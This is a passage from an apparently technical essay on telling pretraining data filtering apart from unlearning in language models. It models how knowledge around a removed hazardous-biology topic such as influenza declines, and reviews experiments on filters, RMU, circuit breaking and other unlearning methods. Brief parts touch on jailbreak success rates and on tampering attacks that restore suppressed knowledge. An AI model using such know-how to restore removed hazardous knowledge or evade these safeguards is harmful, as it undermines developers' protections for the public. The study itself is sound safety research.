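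Documents that never state a fact seem to help a model learn it, perhaps by connecting its two halves through a third thing. Some of the remaining accuracy may also come from documents used earlier in training, which the experiment did not change. Either way, an examiner who counts only the documents that state a fact will miss some of the documents the model learned it from.

### From tokens of Spanish to loss

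Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of exposure more directly, using a language in place of a topic. They trained a series of small models on all of a set of short children's stories in English, plus increasing amounts of the same stories translated into Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish text. Because the English data stayed the same, differences in loss could be attributed to the amount of Spanish.

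The resulting curve converts a loss on Spanish into an equivalent number of Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues used it to test a training method that steers knowledge of Spanish into a small set of weights, which they then set to zero. One of these models was trained on 144 million Spanish tokens that were not labeled as Spanish. Its final loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000, or 0.7% as many. Filtering doesn't limit learning in this way, because a model learns from the Spanish tokens the filter misses just as it would in normal training. In their experiments, the filtered model's loss on Spanish fell quickly once even a small share of the Spanish stories got through.

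Influenza would probably give a less dramatic curve. Every Spanish sentence shows a model the same grammar and common words, whereas a sentence about the proteins on influenza's surface teaches it nothing about when flu season starts. But a developer could still draw the same kind of curve by training small models on different amounts of influenza text, and then use it to express a filtered model's remaining knowledge as an equivalent amount of influenza text.

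### A simple model of the loss

These findings suggest a rough way to estimate what a deletion should cost. The following is only an illustration, with round numbers. Suppose that a model's accuracy on a fact found in n training documents is

A(n) = a + b × log₁₀(n)

where b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in exposure. If a filter deletes a share f of those documents, n(1 − f) remain, and the loss is

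A(n) − A(n(1 − f)) = b × log₁₀(1 / (1 − f))

The number of documents cancels out, so the number of points a fact loses depends only on f, the share of its documents that the filter removes. For the same f, a fact from 100 documents loses as many points as a fact from 100,000.

Kandpal and colleagues' figures for BLOOM give a b of about 10 for questions that the model answers in its own words. For four-option questions, b would be nearer 7.5, because guessing gives the right answer to a quarter of the questions the model would otherwise miss. The table uses 15 to make the differences easier to see, and its document counts are invented.

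| Fact | Documents before | Documents after | Removed share | Loss at b = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses use the cell's ribosomes | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5% | 0.3 points |
| Which receptor most rhinoviruses bind to | 2,000 | 800 | 60% | 6 points |
| What influenza's neuraminidase does | 5,000 | 100 | 98% | 25 points |

The loss stays small until the filter has deleted most of the documents. Deleting half of them causes a loss of 4.5 points, and the loss reaches 15 points only when 90% are deleted. When OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, the loss would therefore have been at most about 4.5 points, even on facts that appeared only in those datasets.

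The extra reading of other documents is easy to add. If the filter deletes a share F of the whole training set and the developer keeps the number of tokens the same, the model reads each remaining document 1 / (1 − F) times as often. The loss becomes

b × log₁₀((1 − F) / (1 − f))

With F at 8.42%, as in *Deep Ignorance*, this restores about 0.6 points on every fact. A fact then ends up weaker only if the filter removed a larger share of its documents than of the training set as a whole, and the ribosome fact in the table would gain slightly. This calculation counts rereading a document as equal to reading a new one, which is probably too generous. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* finds that models forget facts faster when they learn them from duplicated text.

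### Removed share and similarity

Under this model, how much a filter weakens knowledge of a topic depends on how much of the text about that topic it removes, not on how similar the topic is to influenza. HIV is also an RNA virus, and an embedding search may well rank it close to influenza. But HIV has an enormous literature of its own, and a precise influenza filter would leave most of it in place. Researchers often use ferrets to study influenza because the receptors in their airways resemble those in humans, so much of the writing about ferret airways is probably in influenza papers. An embedding search would rank the article on ferrets far from influenza, among other small mammals, but the filter could remove most of what the language model would have read about ferret airways.

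A ripple curve plotted against similarity will therefore mix facts that filtering should damage with facts it should leave intact. The curve may still slope on average, because topics close to influenza more often share documents with it. But a shallow or flat curve doesn't rule out filtering.

*Rewriting History* offers some indirect support for looking at documents instead of similarity. In a further experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that OLMo 2 had just learned to answer and searched for the training documents behind them in two ways, by matching keywords and by comparing embeddings. Replacing the documents found by keyword lowered accuracy more in all six comparisons. On MMLU questions, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell 38 points with keyword search and 28 with embeddings. The two searches may have selected different numbers of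 documents, so this is only suggestive.

The model also implies that widely taught prerequisites should survive filtering almost untouched. In Section 1's illustration of a gradual decline, filtering lowered the score on prerequisite facts from 80% to 60%. With b at 15, a 20-point loss requires a removed share of about 95%, so the filter would have to delete nearly every document explaining how viruses use ribosomes. That is implausible for anything in a school textbook. Widely taught prerequisites should also survive refusal training, which deletes nothing, so finding them intact does little to tell the two methods apart.

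Specialised prerequisites are more informative. To understand how influenza enters a cell, a student has to know about sialic acids, the sugars on the cell's surface that the virus attaches to. Sialic acids matter elsewhere in biology, but some details about them probably appear mainly in work on influenza. An examiner should look for facts that are needed for the target topic and rarely taught without it.

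Without the developer's training data, the examiner can only estimate what share of the documents about each fact was removed. The examiner could run a plausible filter over a public collection of web text and count how many of the documents about each fact it deletes. O'Brien and colleagues have published code for one such filter. Kandpal and colleagues give some reason to think that a public collection would be a fair substitute. They counted the relevant documents for each question in five training sets collected in different ways, and the rank correlations between the sets were 0.87 to 0.97. The examiner would still be guessing at the developer's filter, and a narrower filter would give very different shares.

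With these estimates, the examiner can plot each loss against both removed share and similarity. If the developer filtered the data, the losses should follow removed share more closely than similarity. There is no reason to expect this pattern in a model that only learned to refuse influenza questions. An unlearned model might show it if the developer's forget set resembles the documents a filter would have deleted.

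### Where the model fails

Accuracy can't keep rising with every tenfold increase, because it stops at 100%. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the model's number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. If removing some of a topic's documents has the same effect as shrinking S by the same share, a 60% cut lowers a quality of 0.50 by about 0.05 but a quality of 0.90 by only 0.02. A 98% cut lowers them by about 0.19 and 0.10. Topics that the model barely knew already have low quality, so even a 98% cut lowers a quality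 of 0.10 by only 0.05.

On this curve, well-known prerequisites are even safer from loss than the simple model predicts, and the largest losses are in facts the reference model knows moderately well. The examiner should therefore choose neighbouring questions that comparison models often get right but sometimes miss. The numbers are rough because Smith and colleagues didn't alter any training data, and size and topic together explained only 60% of the variation. Models with the same number of parameters differed in quality by up to 23 points.

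A model can learn almost nothing from material that makes up too small a share of its training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) trained 70-million-parameter models on ordinary web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. When the biographies made up 25% of the text or less, the models memorised almost none of them. Accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. At 20%, a model had still learned almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

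Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model lowers its loss most by learning web text, and the biographies become worth storing only when their share of the training data passes a threshold. If a filter pushed a neighbouring topic below such a threshold, the model could lose nearly all of its knowledge of that topic, whereas the simple formula predicts a drop of a few points. The threshold falls as models grow, and these models were tiny by current standards. The invented people also all appeared equally often in the data, so they crossed the threshold together. Real facts vary in frequency, which may make the change more gradual.

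The formula also treats every document as equally useful. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something related. If a filter deletes the detailed papers on rhinoviruses and leaves passing mentions in news stories, the model will lose more knowledge than the share of documents removed suggests.

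A more serious problem is that a model can infer some facts from others. As f approaches 100%, the predicted loss grows without limit, but a model may still answer correctly about something it has never read. If it knows that influenza is an RNA virus and that most RNA viruses copy their genes with little error-checking, it can conclude that influenza mutates quickly. In a multiple-choice test, it may only need to rule out three wrong options. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that individual documents tend to have more influence on a model's answers to factual questions than on its answers to reasoning questions. The removed share should therefore predict losses best on questions that ask for a single fact, such as the name of a receptor. Questions that require reasoning can mislead in both directions, because a model can pass one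 without having read about its subject, or fail one when every document on its subject survived but the filter removed another fact needed for the answer.

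## What has been measured in models trained on filtered data

The previous section estimated that filtering only slightly reduces a model's knowledge of most facts near influenza, but greatly reduces its knowledge of the few that appear mainly in influenza papers. Researchers have tested effects of this kind by training one model on filtered data and another on the full set, which gives each filtered model an exact reference. The largest of these models has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In most cases, knowledge next to the removed topic fell much less than it would in the gradual decline that people usually expect, and some filtered models had the sharp gap that people tend to associate with suppression. The size of the drop depended on how broad the filter was, how much harmless text it discarded, and what the developers trained on instead.

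### A narrow filter and a broad one

Shilov and colleagues directly tested the effect of filter breadth in their Wikipedia experiment. They trained models with 254 million parameters on the English edition, about 3.7 billion tokens, and used Wikipedia's topic classifier to assign each article a single subject. The narrow filter removed only the biology articles, which held 3.7% of the tokens. The broad filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and the earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those given filtered data trained more on the remaining articles.

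They then measured each model's loss on unseen articles in three groups. The first was biology, the second was the three related subjects that only the broad filter removed, and the third was general text on culture, geography, history and society. A rise in loss is hard to interpret on its own, because getting from 3 to 2 takes far more training than getting from 10 to 9. So they also trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve to each group of articles,

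loss = α × C^(−β)

where C is the computing power used in training, and α and β are constants. The curve shows how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach a filtered model's loss. A penalty of 95% means that an unfiltered model would do equally well with 5% of the compute, and a negative penalty means that the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General text |
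|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The narrow filter left a fairly sharp gap. The broad filter produced something much closer to a gradual decline, but only because it also removed articles on related subjects. An examiner who believed the developer had filtered only biology would misread this result as damage spreading from biology. Removing the extra articles barely reduced the model's knowledge of biology any further. Its knowledge of the related subjects fell less than its knowledge of biology, perhaps because articles on places and history also mention diseases, climates and minerals.

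Dividing the damage to related knowledge by the damage to the target gives a neighbour-to-target ratio, which allows comparisons between models that lost different amounts. Using the penalties in the table, the ratio is 7% for the narrow filter, 38% for gradient masking and 70% for the broad filter. But penalties bunch together near 100%, where a step from 95% to 99% is a fivefold drop in equivalent compute. A logarithmic scale is closer to how loss behaves. On that scale, the ratios are about 2%, 10% and 34%, assuming that loss falls equally fast with compute on both kinds of text. The order is the same on both scales, but the ratios differ so much that an examiner should choose the scale before looking at any results.

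Gradient masking, in the table's last row, is the method from the Spanish experiment and removes no text. In each layer of the network, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Training on a biology article changed only the weights in these reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles could change any weight. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

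This model had trained on every article about medicine and chemistry, but its loss on related text was as high as if it had trained with 38% less compute. This is likely because once the reserved weights handle biology, biological passages in other articles mostly change those weights too, so removing the weights also removes some of what the model learned from medical articles. A model can therefore do moderately worse on topics near the target even though its developer never deleted a document.

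Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare, using history, biography and transportation as the related subjects, and found much the same pattern. Both experiments used small models and only Wikipedia text, and measured loss rather than answers to questions. Biology also makes up a larger share of Wikipedia than a hazardous topic would usually make up of a training set.

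### A target that shares no documents with its neighbours

A filter for prose almost always removes some text about other subjects. Protein models let researchers study filtering without this problem. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 50 million protein sequences. Each sequence is a string of letters that stand for amino acids, and the model learns to predict hidden letters from the rest. A database records which organism each protein comes from, so the filter can identify viral proteins without guessing from their content, and a viral protein sequence contains no passages about other subjects.

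The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, 4.8% of the data. In a model with 650 million parameters, this raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, so the model typically gave the right amino acid a probability about 15% lower. The loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's for every model size and filter.

The model could still have become worse on the non-viral proteins most similar to viral ones without much change in the non-viral average. The filter removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins, roughly 4% of the total, because they resembled viral ones. If the 3,000 non-viral test proteins were a representative sample, about 120 of them would resemble viral proteins this closely. Even if the model got as much worse on each of those as it did on the viral proteins, the average would rise by only about 0.006,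 which is within the range of shifts that Maiwald and colleagues report.

Maiwald and colleagues also trained 650-million-parameter models on data that excluded either the viral families that infect humans or those that infect any organism whose cells have a nucleus. In both cases, the loss rose mostly for the removed families and the other viral families were largely unaffected, so the models had sharp gaps even between sibling groups. The exceptions were mainly families with few test sequences, where the estimates are noisy. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the models depended on data from each family and did not readily generalise from one to another.

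Testing only one topic can miss a removal, as influenza showed in a separate test. The test compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, the average correlation across 31 viral experiments fell by 0.124. It fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for influenza's family, over nine experiments. An examiner who tested only influenza would have found almost nothing missing, even though the model had trained on no viral proteins. In general, the filter did the most damage to families whose sequences the unfiltered model predicted well, and it predicted those of retroviruses best.

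Results from proteins are a limited guide to models trained on prose, because facts about viruses explain one another in a way that protein sequences don't. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind. But they found almost no slope when there were almost no shared documents, which fits the idea that a filter damages neighbouring knowledge mainly through the documents it removes.

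### Removing documents and removing tokens

Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine and tried to preserve biology, a neighbouring topic that shares documents with it. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They measured loss on PubMed papers for medicine, bioRxiv preprints for biology, and papers on physics, mathematics, philosophy and similar subjects as a distant control.

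The document filter was accurate by the usual measures, but it still discarded a lot of non-medical text. It flagged 18% of the documents, and only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. It also missed a lot of medical text, because 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens. One version of the token filter left medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. The other version replaced them with a placeholder.

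For the largest models, an unfiltered model could match the document-filtered model's loss on medical text with about one thirtieth of the compute. This is close to the narrow Wikipedia filter's result, a 95% penalty, which corresponds to one twentieth. When tokens were replaced by placeholders, the unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the compute to match the filtered model's loss. On multiple-choice tests, both kinds of filtering left the models around chance on two medical examinations. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on a US licensing exam and on the medical subjects of MMLU, but equally well on biology. Token filtering therefore reduced medical knowledge further without noticeably extending the loss to other subjects. Rathi and Radford do note that it slightly reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to the filter's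 boundary, but not in other subjects.

The boundary of the removed topic depended on the paper's definition of medicine, which included human physiology, virology and immunology but left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. A test of "related" knowledge that included physiology would therefore have measured part of what the filter was meant to remove. An examiner rarely knows the developer's definition, and so should check whether the gaps in the model's knowledge end at a boundary that someone writing filtering instructions might have chosen.

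The document-filtered model's open-ended answers showed that it had also lost some everyday knowledge. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it said that a cold occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F. A token-filtered model attributed botulism to bullying and social media. The unfiltered model answered both questions sensibly. The filtered models seem to have relied on another meaning of a word or on a similar-looking word, which is hard to explain if they had the correct answers and were withholding them. However, these models were small, and gaps in a larger model's knowledge might be harder to detect.

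The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was less selective than its two-step design suggests. Both of the main filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues describe were pretrained on data filtered by the keyword list alone. The classifier meant to keep harmless documents was used only in the last stage of training, and only for one of the two models. Shilov and colleagues link their precision and recall figures to the removal of more than 8% of the data. The keyword list alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, so the figures may describe the list rather than the classifier.

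A filter with low precision could leave a visible slope in neighbouring knowledge or almost none, depending on how much of the training set covers neighbouring subjects. If 56% of the discarded documents were harmless, as those figures imply, they made up 4.7% of the training set. Suppose for illustration that they were all general biology. If biology accounted for 10% of the training set, the filter would have removed almost half of it, and the simple exposure model from the previous section, with 15 points gained for each tenfold increase in exposure, predicts a loss of about 4 points on a typical biology fact. If biology accounted for 30%, the predicted loss would be about 1 point.

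### What the developer trains on instead

When a developer replaces the removed tokens with more of the remaining data, the model can improve on distant subjects, as both filtered Wikipedia models did. Something similar may have happened in the protein models. On a test of predicting which parts of a folded protein touch each other, the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viruses lost 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and gained 0.6 on the others. Such gains make a ripple curve drop below zero far from the target, and an examiner who uses distant subjects to correct for general ability will slightly overestimate the loss nearby.

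A developer can also choose replacement documents that protect the neighbouring subjects. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final stage of 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. For one of the two filtered models, they ran the classifier on the final-stage documents that the keyword list had flagged. The classifier rejected 4.96% of all the documents in that stage, and they replaced these with flagged documents it had approved. The replacements contained at least two suspect terms but were not classified as hazardous, so many were probably ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues say they did this to keep the proportion of scientific text about the same.

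The replacement could have more than doubled the amount of this borderline text in the final stage. The keyword list flagged 9.36% of the final-stage documents, and the classifier approved some of these, equal to 4.40% of all documents in that stage. With the replacements added, borderline documents could have made up as much as 9.36%.

That still wouldn't make up for what the list removed earlier. Suppose the classifier would have approved the same proportion of the flagged pretraining documents, and all documents are equally long. The unfiltered model would then have trained on about 22 billion tokens of harmless but flagged text, and the model with replacements on fewer than 5 billion. Under the exposure model, the model with replacements would lose about 10 points on a fact that appears only in such documents, and about 3 on a fact with half its appearances elsewhere. Without the replacements,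 it would never have encountered the first fact in training, and would have lost 4 or 5 points on the second. These estimates are rough, partly because text near the end of training may have more influence than the same amount at the start.

Adding biology can also raise scores on the target itself. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewrote papers on hazardous biology to contain false information and added them to the final stage of training, hoping the models would learn the errors. Instead, this often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous-biology questions. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the test. Replacement documents that share the target's vocabulary might do this too, making the gap look shallower without teaching the model the removed facts.

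### When a test finds no loss

O'Brien and colleagues report no apparent loss of ability outside biology on several tests of reasoning and general knowledge, including MMLU without its biology subjects. Knowledge within biology could still decline gradually closer to the removed topic.

Even the separate scores for the two biology subjects could easily miss a loss. MMLU has 454 test questions on the two subjects combined. If both models score around 45% and their answers have a correlation of 0.5, a loss would have to be about 6.5 percentage points for the test to detect it 80% of the time, which is almost a third of the models' margin over guessing. The exposure model predicts smaller losses than this for most general biology, especially school biology.

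The same problem affects a result from Rathi and Radford, who also used MMLU and write that their filtered models showed "no noticeable degradation" on the subjects they wanted to keep. If their biology test consisted of the same 454 questions, a drop of 3 or 4 points would usually have gone undetected. They also mention a slight drop in biology after token filtering, which is compatible with the first statement if the drop was too small to stand out. The loss on bioRxiv papers is a more sensitive measure because every token in thousands of papers contributes to it, but an outside examiner can use it only if the developer gives access to the probability the model assigns to each token.

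In Chen and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic, the filter lowered the hazardous-knowledge score by only 2.9 points. If related subjects had lost half as much as the target, which would be a very gradual decline, their loss would be about 1.5 points. With scores near 50%, detecting that loss would take about 8,700 questions, even if both models answered the same ones. The finding of no significant drop in ordinary chemistry and biology is therefore weak evidence of how steeply the loss declines outside the target subject.

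Question format also affects scores. O'Brien and colleagues first tested their models on hazardous-biology questions in the usual multiple-choice format, with all four options in the prompt. They also presented each answer separately and compared the probabilities the model gave them. The filtered models fell to chance only in the second format, probably because listing the options together let them rule some out or use other clues. An examiner who tests target questions in one format and neighbouring questions in another could therefore find a slope that isn't there or miss a real one.

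O'Brien and colleagues found a clear difference between filtering and unlearning in a test where the models could read the answer. They took 1,000 abstracts of papers on hazardous biology and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each one. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, but models unlearned with circuit breaking did badly. The filtered models could therefore still follow a biological text. This didn't require much background, since the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. Both methods had similarly minor effects on general tests. The models from the study are public, so an examiner can use them to calibrate a new test.

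### The slope to expect

With these measurements, we can improve on the simple prediction that filtering causes a gradual decline. The table applies the exposure model, with the same 15 points, to four invented filters. Each percentage is the share of a topic's text that the filter removes, after any replacement.

| Filter | Loss on influenza | Loss on rhinoviruses | Loss on ribosomes |
|---|---|---|---|
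| Tokens about influenza | 25 points (98%) | 0.3 points (5%) | 0.1 points (1%) |
| Documents about influenza | 25 points (98%) | 3.3 points (40%) | 0.3 points (5%) |
| The same, with other virology added back | 25 points (98%) | 1.5 points (20%) | 0.3 points (5%) |
| Documents about any respiratory virus | 25 points (98%) | 25 points (98%) | 0.5 points (8%) |

On a test with a few hundred questions per band, the first three filters would all appear to leave a sharp gap. Their largest effect outside influenza is the 3.3-point loss on rhinoviruses, which would take about 1,500 questions to detect if the reference model scores around 70%. In many cases the slope is already too shallow to detect, and greater precision and well-chosen replacements both make it shallower.

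The fourth filter has a much larger effect, but the measured result depends on how the test groups the topics. If the band of adjacent facts contains only respiratory viruses, the model will seem to lack the whole band. If half the questions are about HIV and other viruses that the filter left alone, the average loss will be around 12 or 13 points and the ripple curve will slope gently downwards, even though the model would know some of these topics almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

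An examiner who sees a gradual decline should therefore look at the loss for each topic as well as the average for the band. Two clusters of losses, one near zero and one near the loss on the target, suggest a broad filter with a definite boundary, and the topics in the second cluster may indicate what the developer meant to remove. The protein models came close to this pattern. Moderate losses on nearly every topic would fit a filter that discards many mixed documents, though gradient masking might produce them too. With only five questions per article, as in RippleBench, the score for a single topic is too noisy to distinguish these patterns, so the examiner would need to write many more questions on fewer topics.

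The gap between the removed topic and the knowledge around it is probably sharper in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a greater effect on medicine as models grew, and that larger models could make up for aggressive filtering by learning from the remaining text. The protein results are similar. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, correlation in the mutation test for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered model but only 0.071 in the model trained without viruses. For non-viral proteins, the two improved by almost exactly the same amount. If these trends continue, filtering a current frontier model's training data would leave a deeper gap in the target topic and do less damage to related knowledge. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend for the target could reverse if very large models learn enough from what a filter misses.

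## What has been measured in models that were unlearned

A filter damages related knowledge through the documents it removes. An unlearned model has already trained on those documents, so any loss around influenza comes from how the developer later changed its weights. Some unlearned models have the sharp gap that people usually expect. In others, the loss gradually shrinks with distance from the target, much as it is supposed to in a filtered model, and a few models get worse at everything. The result depends on the method, how long the developer runs it and, to a large extent, the text used to protect other topics.

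### How the damage spreads

Gradient difference, one of the simplest methods, trains the model to minimise

λ × (loss on the retain set) − (loss on the forget set)

where λ sets how strongly to protect the retain set. Each step makes the forget passages less probable and the retain passages more probable. But the same weights serve many topics. A passage on how influenza enters a cell uses the ordinary vocabulary of virology, and much of what it describes is true of other viruses too. Making that passage less probable also makes similar statements about rhinoviruses less probable. The retain set counteracts this only where it uses the same knowledge, and a set of general encyclopedia articles will rarely mention how a rhinovirus binds to its receptor.

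Gradient difference also has no natural stopping point, which *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching* calls the missing targets problem. Ideally, the developer would raise the loss on a passage only to the level of a model that never saw it. Without such a model, the developer doesn't know that level, which may differ between passages. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces the problem by comparing the model with its original version and making smaller updates as the two diverge.

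RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the activations at one layer and minimises

‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the model's activations, h₀ is the original model's, u is a fixed random direction, c is a chosen length and α is the weight on the retain set. After training, a passage about influenza produces activations that the later layers cannot use. The more the activations for a question about rhinoviruses resemble those for the forget passages at that layer, the worse the model answers it. Circuit breaking, described in Section 1, is similar, but it moves the activations away from their original direction rather than towards a chosen one.

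Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains the model to imitate a model that doesn't know the subject. With this target, training puts less pressure on the model to change further once it behaves as if it lacks that knowledge.

Unlearning one topic can also cause losses on distant topics. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* reports that a model that unlearns the steps for theft may also stop giving the steps for making a bomb. Unlearning with 100 training examples cut the success rate of jailbreaks from more than 70% to less than 10% on harmful questions that the training had not covered. The paper attributes this to similarities between harmful answers, including their phrasing, shared steps and internal representations in the model. Theft and explosives would be far apart in a Wikipedia search, so an examiner who finds losses on distant topics should check whether a developer would also consider those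 topics dangerous.

### Eight ways to unlearn the same biology

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. The forget set was 1,600 passages from biology papers, each up to 512 tokens. The retain set was up to 1,600 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so biology had no special protection. They saved eight versions of the model per method and reported the one with the best balance of forgetting and general ability.

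The original model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, 64% on MMLU and 7.8 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of longer written answers. For each method, the table shows how many points the model lost on WMDP-Bio and MMLU, and its MT-Bench score afterwards.

| Method | What it does | WMDP-Bio loss | MMLU loss | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss on the forget set | 45 | 12 | 1.3 |
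| TAR | Also trains against attempts to restore the knowledge | 42 | 10 | 1.2 |
| RMU | Steers activations in a random direction | 44 | 5 | 6.8 |
| RMU + LAT | RMU, trained under attacks on the activations | 38 | 4 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | Makes activations resemble random noise | 41 | 5 | 7.1 |
| ELM | Imitates an ignorant model | 46 | 5 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | Steers activations away from the original direction | 44 | 3 | 7.6 |
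| PB&J | Removes directions linked to the target | 39 | 1 | 7.8 |

All eight models scored between 24% and 32% on WMDP-Bio, the target benchmark, but they differed far more in what else they lost.

The MMLU averages show roughly how far the damage spread. About ten of the 57 subjects are close to biology or medicine. If a model had scored 75% in all ten and then fallen to guessing, its average would drop by about 9 points, assuming every subject counts equally. Gradient difference lost 12 points and TAR lost 10, so the damage almost certainly went beyond biology and medicine. The other six lost 5 points or less, which could all have come from those ten subjects. Even PB&J's one-point loss could mean a fall of nearly 6 points in each of them.

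Che and colleagues report that the gradient difference and TAR models also struggled with basic fluency. An examiner would notice this after a few answers, long before having enough questions to draw a ripple curve.

Rinberg and colleagues tested models from the same release with RippleBench-Bio. Every method reduced accuracy most near the target and less with distance, but still somewhat on distant topics. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance grew. Circuit breaking and PB&J left scores on distant topics close to those of the original model. With gradient difference and TAR, the losses persisted as distance grew. In an earlier manuscript, Rinberg and colleagues reported that both scored more than 25% below the original model on the target topics, with measurable losses well beyond rank 50.

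These slopes are evidence against reading a gradual decline as a sign of filtering. Llama 3 had learned the biology, and the methods' developers meant to remove only part of it, yet knowledge around the target still declined gradually. The true slopes may be somewhat steeper than published, because RippleBench counts many questions at several distances, which smooths the curve (Section 2).

The curve also changes during training. With RMU, accuracy fell steadily from one saved version of the model to the next. With ELM, accuracy near the target dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered. With gradient difference, accuracy fell and then recovered somewhat. Two developers could therefore use the same method and forget set but release models with different curves because they stopped training at different times.

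Rinberg and colleagues argue that the shape of the curve depends mostly on the method and hardly on the base model. They found nearly identical ELM curves in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and a compressed version of Yi 34B, though Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral, so only three are separate base models. They make the same claim for RMU, but tested it only on Llama and Zephyr. If the claim held generally, an examiner could identify the method by comparing a model's curve with those of known methods, but the experiments described below suggest that this would often fail.

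### The drop right next to the target

Unlearned models do much worse on WMDP-Bio than on generated questions about the closest Wikipedia topics (Section 2). Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and conclude that unlearning suppresses the WMDP examples more than the underlying concepts.

Che and colleagues trained the models on passages from biology papers, not on the WMDP questions. They used WMDP scores to choose which version of each model to report, but this could lower the scores only slightly. The models must have failed the questions because the questions resemble the papers in some way.

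The comparison also uses raw scores, which could differ because one set of questions is harder. Knowledge-deltas correct for some of that difference in difficulty. On WMDP-Bio, the eight models lost 38 to 46 points. In the earlier manuscript, gradient difference and TAR had the steepest drops on generated questions about the same topics, at "over 25%". That figure is only a lower bound and could mean points or a share of the original score, but it suggests a considerably smaller loss than on WMDP-Bio. The other six methods had smaller drops. So the gap seems to remain when deltas replace raw scores, even between two sets of questions about the same topics.

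That still doesn't show that unlearning is precise. A moderately damaged model may fail specialist questions and pass easy ones, even if the undamaged model would have done equally well on both. WMDP-Bio also can't measure further damage once a model is guessing. ELM and gradient difference lowered scores on it by 46 and 45 points, but gradient difference did more damage on the generated questions.

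The other likely cause is wording. WMDP questions and the forget set both use the vocabulary of research papers, whereas the generated questions use the vocabulary of an encyclopedia. Methods such as RMU respond to whatever makes a text resemble the forget passages, which probably includes technical vocabulary. This would also explain why O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken models did badly on questions about biology abstracts even when the prompt included the abstract.

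Rinberg and colleagues have described their results in opposite ways, depending on which questions they compared. In their earlier manuscript, they emphasise the WMDP questions and conclude that unlearning creates "sharp discontinuities rather than smooth gradients". In the later version, they also report the gap, but describe a gradual recovery for most methods when they compare only the generated questions. An examiner who wrote technical questions about influenza and encyclopedic ones about neighbouring topics would see a sharp gap in the same models that show a gradual recovery when all the questions come from one source.

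### What the retain set protects

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a more detailed test, SUITE, built around narrow topics that a model should forget, such as the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. For each topic, they wrote 25 facts to forget and sorted related questions into 16 tiers. The closest tier covers other facts about the same subject, such as the year of the shuttle's first flight. Later tiers cover the *Columbia* disaster, other space missions and other accidents. Models write their own answers, so guessing affects the scores much less than in a four-option test.

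In one experiment, Peleg and colleagues unlearned the disaster from Llama 3.2 3B with a retain set that covered only tiers 1 to 5. They then tested the models on the retain questions and on new ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Their method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse questions about the target.

| Model | Retain questions used in training | Closest tier | Tiers 1–5, new questions | Tiers 6–15 | General knowledge |
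|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 44 | 36 | 48 | 86 |
| Gradient difference | 45 | 0 | 14 | 19 | 64 |
| NPO | 77 | 16 | 21 | 38 | 85 |
| RMU | 26 | 0 | 38 | 45 | 84 |
| JensUn++ | 24 | 0 | 32 | 43 | 87 |

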